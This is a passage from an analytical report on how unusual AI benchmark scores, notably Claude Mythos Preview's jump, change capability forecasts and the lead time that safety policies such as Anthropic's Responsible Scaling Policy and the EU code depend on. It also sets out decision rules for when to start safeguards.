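| Keep | 159.6 | −2.8 | 161.7 | −0.7 |
| Level shift | 163.4 | +0.9 | 163.3 | +0.8 |
| Slope change, 1.86 times the old pace | 165.5 | +3.0 | 165.3 | +2.8 |
| Slope change, 4.3 times the old pace | 171.4 | +8.9 | 171.0 | +8.5 |

For Anthropic's series, treating the score as a level shift gives the most accurate forecast, while removing it gives a forecast that is too low by about four months of progress. Keeping the score in an ordinary fit also gives too low a forecast, because nine older models lower the fitted line. A random walk with drift, which needs no decision about outliers, gives a forecast of 163.8.

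For the field's series, removing, keeping and shifting give forecasts within about two points of one another, all close to the outcome. Many other companies' releases already supported a trend near 161, so the forecast did not depend on one model from Anthropic. The steeper slope changes fail on both series.

The result also depends somewhat on the estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. If its true public score was 160, which would fit Todd's remark that 161 was slightly too high, the level-shift forecast for Anthropic becomes 162.4, which is almost exactly right. The ranking of the treatments changes little.

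The level shift looks less successful when the comparison is extended to 13 August. It predicts 165.9 for a new Anthropic record on that date, but Anthropic's best score in the snapshot was still Fable 5's 162.5. The ordinary fit that kept Mythos Preview predicts 162.3. This is not quite a fair test, because both lines predict the score of the next record and Anthropic had not yet set one. Fable 5.1 came out too late for the snapshot, and taking its score from a later refit would mix two versions of the scale.

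One successful forecast over 63 days is weak evidence for always choosing a level shift. Applying the same rule to o1 in December 2024 gave a forecast that was 7.1 points too low after a year, because the pace had changed as well. In both cases, removing the unusual models gave a forecast that was too low by more than the level shift's error. Neither forecaster could have known on the release date which treatment was right. By June 2026, the forecaster following Anthropic had one more model of the same class and could largely rule out a fluke. In the earlier case, o3 arrived four months after o1 and scored 147.1, whereas growth from o1's score at the old pace would have brought the frontier to only 144.4.

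## What wrongly removing or keeping a point costs in safety planning

For a company that must have safeguards ready before its models reach a dangerous level of capability, predicting that date four months too late is worse than predicting it four months too early, even though average error counts both mistakes equally. Several safety policies now depend on capability trends, so the treatment of one unusual score can affect when work on safeguards starts.

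### Where safety plans rely on trends

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", probably because AI is automating the research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic judges this from the AECI trend and from internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

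Those trends matter more now that some of the other evidence is less useful. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of research tasks, and a model that failed them could not be close to the threshold. Opus 5 beat the top human standard on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer rule out that a model is close. In September, Anthropic said it was less confident that the risk was low, partly because of this problem and early signs of possible acceleration. It also said that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent speed-up.

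METR had already criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up in research before full automation. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. METR described some of the relevant material, including Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, as non-public.

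The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires AI companies that sign the code to divide certain risks into tiers. For each of these risks, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Leaving out an unusual score is one such assumption, and it can change the estimated date by months.

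### Two readings of Anthropic's index

In September, Anthropic again treated the jump of Claude Mythos Preview as a one-time level shift. On the version of the index it used then, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Claude Mythos 5, released 84 days earlier, scored 159.5. Over that period, the expected gain would be 3.1 points at the old pace of 13.6 points a year and 6.3 points at double that pace. The actual gain of 2.5 points fits the old pace better.

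The scores are only weak evidence for that conclusion. If their errors are independent, Anthropic's intervals imply a standard error of about 3.6 points for the difference, so the difference expected from a doubled pace is only about one standard error from the observed one.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put more weight on a faster pace. It drew on internal data and interviews, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

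Part of that 1.9 could come from the jump. Mythos Preview appeared about halfway through the year after October 2025. With evenly spaced scores, a level shift of 5.8 points in the middle of a year steepens a straight line fitted to that year by 1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7 points a year. Adding this to an unchanged pace of 13.6 gives an apparent ratio of 1.6, which is inside METR's interval. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a ratio of slopes that the pace has changed without also testing for a level shift.

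Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applied to the whole increase, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is below the threshold. The top of the interval, 2.8, would mean about 2.4 times, which is above it.

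The evidence was also close to the threshold in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report said AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

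In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing METR's estimate. There was less to dispute about the other route to the threshold, full automation of AI research, because METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be capable of it. The disagreement is mostly about the pace of progress, and estimates of that pace depend on how the analyst treats a few recent scores.

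### Lead time to a threshold

Suppose a company has decided it needs stronger safeguards once its models score 14 points above where the old trend line is now. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and the newest model is 5.8 points above it. The safeguards take six months to build.

| Explanation of the jump | Time until the threshold | Latest date to start work |
|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong | 12.4 months | 6.4 months from now |
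| Level shift | 7.2 months | 1.2 months from now |
| Level shift, and the pace has doubled | 3.6 months | 2.4 months ago |

Discarding the score leaves the forecast with 14 points to go at 13.6 points a year, which takes about 12.4 months. If the score marks a level shift, only 8.2 points remain, so discarding it makes the predicted date 5.1 months too late. If the pace has also doubled, those 8.2 points take half as long.

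Waiting for the next release would help to identify a faulty score. A company that waited 63 days (the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) before starting would still have more than four months to spare if the score was wrong. But it would be almost a month late after a level shift, and about four and a half months late if the pace had doubled.

An annual review could come after a model has already crossed the threshold. Under the EU code, companies must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a model's capabilities have changed materially. A company that discards the unusual score expects to reach the threshold just after its next annual review. If the jump was a level shift, the model reaches the threshold almost five months before that review, and the company has discarded the evidence that should have prompted an earlier one.

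The dates in the table are less exact than they look. At 13.6 points a year, each point of error in the newest score moves the level-shift date by almost a month. If the error is as large as Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview allows, that date could be as little as 3.8 or as much as 9.6 months away.

### When to prepare

Let *p* be the probability that the jump reflects a real and lasting change. Preparing too late costs *L*, and preparing needlessly costs *E*. If the company waits, its expected loss is *pL*. If it prepares, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*E*, because preparation is wasted only when the change is not real. Preparing is better when

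*p* > *E*/(*E* + *L*).

If being late is ten times as bad as preparing needlessly, the company should prepare whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad, and about 1% if being late is 100 times as bad.

So a planner can believe that a score is probably wrong and still have good reason to act on it. The sceptic in the earlier example of weighted forecasts gave an additive outlier a probability of 80% and a lasting change of either kind 15% in total. Removing the score might well produce that sceptic's best single forecast, but at a cost ratio of ten, a 15% chance of a lasting change is enough to justify preparing.

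The same reasoning gives a planning date when each additional month late or early makes the outcome worse. If each month late is ten times as bad as each month early, the best planning date is the one by which the threshold has a 9% chance of being reached. Suppose a planner gives 50% to the date in the first row of the table, 40% to the second and 10% to the third. The average date is 9.4 months away, but the planner should work to 3.6 months. If the weight on the third row, the doubled pace, falls from 10% to 8%, the planning date jumps to 7.2 months. A plan this sensitive to two percentage points should be based on a wider range of possible paces than the three in the table.

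Nobody knows *L* or *E*, but the rule needs only their ratio. The loss from a late safeguard could range from nothing to a catastrophe, and the losses from needless preparation, such as delayed products and staff taken away from other risks, are easy to leave out. A planner can calculate the ratio at which the decision changes, which is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the sceptic's *p* of 15%, that is 5.7. People who can't agree on how bad a late safeguard would be may still agree on whether it would be more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary one.

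Preparation may also fail. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises from 9% to 17%.

False alarms are a more serious difficulty, because the rule treats each decision separately. A company that acts on every case with a probability of exactly 9% will prepare needlessly about ten times out of eleven, and staff and regulators may stop taking the warnings seriously before one proves correct. The company could allow for this by counting lost trust as part of *E*. If the lost trust from each false alarm does twice as much harm as the wasted work, *E* triples and the threshold rises to 23%. These figures are invented, and the damage probably grows with each false alarm, which a fixed *E* doesn't capture.

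A company needs less evidence to start a precaution if it can stop early. Suppose a year of extra security costs 12 units and being late costs 120. If the company must commit to the whole year in advance, preparing is worthwhile when the chance that the jump is real exceeds 9%. If it can cancel after two months, when the next model shows whether the score was a fluke, needless preparation costs only 2 units and the threshold falls below 2%. Extra monitoring and temporary access limits are fairly easy to reverse, so a company should be willing to start them on much weaker evidence than it would need to build a new data centre or cancel a product.

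Wrongly removing a point can lead to an action that can't be reversed. For example, a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so before publishing, it should be slow to dismiss an unusually high score as an error.

### How common are real jumps?

The value of *p* should depend partly on how often technologies advance suddenly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, reports on a search for such advances in nearly forty technological trends. Ten events each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. On average, about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this size.

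The 1.4% figure is not the chance that an unusual AI score is real, because the study counted only real advances. To estimate *p*, a forecaster needs to know how many apparent jumps turned out to be mistakes. AI Impacts also chose many of its trends because people expected to find jumps in them, so the figure is probably too high for technology in general. But a jump of 5.8 points is only about five months of progress, and advances that small must be far more common than ones worth a century.

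A larger dataset gives some evidence about what follows an advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records for electronic components and examined 29 capabilities in detail. They defined each capability's frontier as roughly the best 1% of products each year, and counted a rise of more than about 26% since the previous observation as a substantial advance.

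Most episodes of substantial advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, measured in logarithms, whereas steady growth would put a third in each year. The pattern looks more like a series of level shifts than lasting changes in pace. An older study of 14 technologies by Sood and Tellis, which M'Hamdi and Jeong cite, also found steps separated by periods of little improvement.

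Two features of the method make this result more likely. Every window starts with a large gain, so the first year would usually have more than its share of the window's total gain even if gains in different years were unrelated. The frontier is also a running maximum, so a faulty product record that raised it would look like a lasting advance, as it would in an AI frontier series. Separately, annual data can't distinguish a sudden jump in one month from twelve months of fast but steady growth, and AI forecasters need that distinction.

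M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the next advance for 204 capabilities. Forecasts that included information about the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts from the frontier's own history. Signs of an approaching jump may be hard to find in other technologies too.

There are only a handful of AI cases to learn from. The gains of o1 and Mythos Preview lasted, while Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard rating and the highest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliable. Analysts remember these cases because they were striking, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often large jumps are real. But they make it hard to defend a probability below 9% that a large jump is real once it has passed its first checks.

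### The flagged ozone readings

The best-known warning against discarding outliers is the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular account, NASA's software had deleted the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it went back to the data after the British announcement.

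Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, remember it differently. *The Discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) explains that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone in a column of air, but did not delete them. No reliable measurement had been that low before. In July 1984, while checking data from the previous October, the team noticed a surge in flagged readings over Antarctica.

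The NASA team compared the satellite readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units. This suggested the satellite was wrong, but the error was in the ground station's figures. The team came to accept the low readings and submitted a summary for a scientific conference before the British paper appeared, but Farman and colleagues published first. They had also been cautious, replacing their ageing instrument and seeing the low values continue.

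So the true story is a weaker argument against automatic flags than the popular version. The flag preserved the readings and eventually drew attention to them. The delay arose because nobody looked closely for about nine months, and then an independent check gave the wrong answer. Similarly, some evaluators of Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills tested only an early version and concluded that the model was unremarkable. One reassuring check is not enough to settle the question if missing a real change would do serious harm.

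### Reporting a forecast with a flagged point

A forecaster should publish the results with and without the unusual score, along with the date that each plausible outlier type implies. In the example, a planner who sees only "12.4 months" cannot tell that the estimate could also be 7.2 or 3.6 months. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's acceleration is uncomfortably wide, but it is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

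Forecasters should also say which type of jump their main forecast assumes. Anthropic does this when it describes Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time shift, and its chart keeps the line fitted to earlier models so readers can see the size of the jump. Forecasters should state their rules for including models, too. Opus 5 had the highest AECI score Anthropic had measured at the time, yet Anthropic plotted it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope calculation. This probably didn't hide an acceleration, since Opus 5 scored less than a point above Mythos 5 and would if anything have flattened the recent trend. But outside readers can trust such an exclusion more easily if the company announces the rule before it has the score.

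The forecaster should decide in advance what evidence would change the assumed outlier type. After Opus 5, Anthropic said that it would keep monitoring how new models scored against the trend, but did not say which scores would change its conclusion. After the 5.8-point jump, the score for Mythos 5 was predicted to fall by 3.5 points if the jump was an error and to rise by 2.3 points if it was a level shift. A forecaster could have committed in advance to dropping the level-shift assumption if the score fell by more than 0.6 points, the midpoint of the two predictions.

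Distinguishing a level shift from a doubled pace takes longer, because their predictions move apart by only 1.1 points a month. If the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points, as in the comparison of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the predictions will be two standard errors apart only after 4.8 months, but at a doubled pace the model reaches the threshold in 3.6 months. More models or more precise scores would shorten the wait, but a company can't count on confirming a doubling from the trend in time. It also needs to name other evidence, such as results on unsaturated tasks or measurements of how much work AI is doing in the company's research.

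Flagging a score should start an investigation with a named person in charge and a deadline. Rerunning a test and confirming which version of the model it used takes little effort compared with the harm of being late, so by the decision rule these checks are worthwhile even when a real change seems very unlikely. The deadline should come from the plan. In the example, work on the safeguards must start within 1.2 months if the jump is a level shift. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which leaves time for one thorough retest and perhaps a second, if the first begins as soon as the score is flagged.
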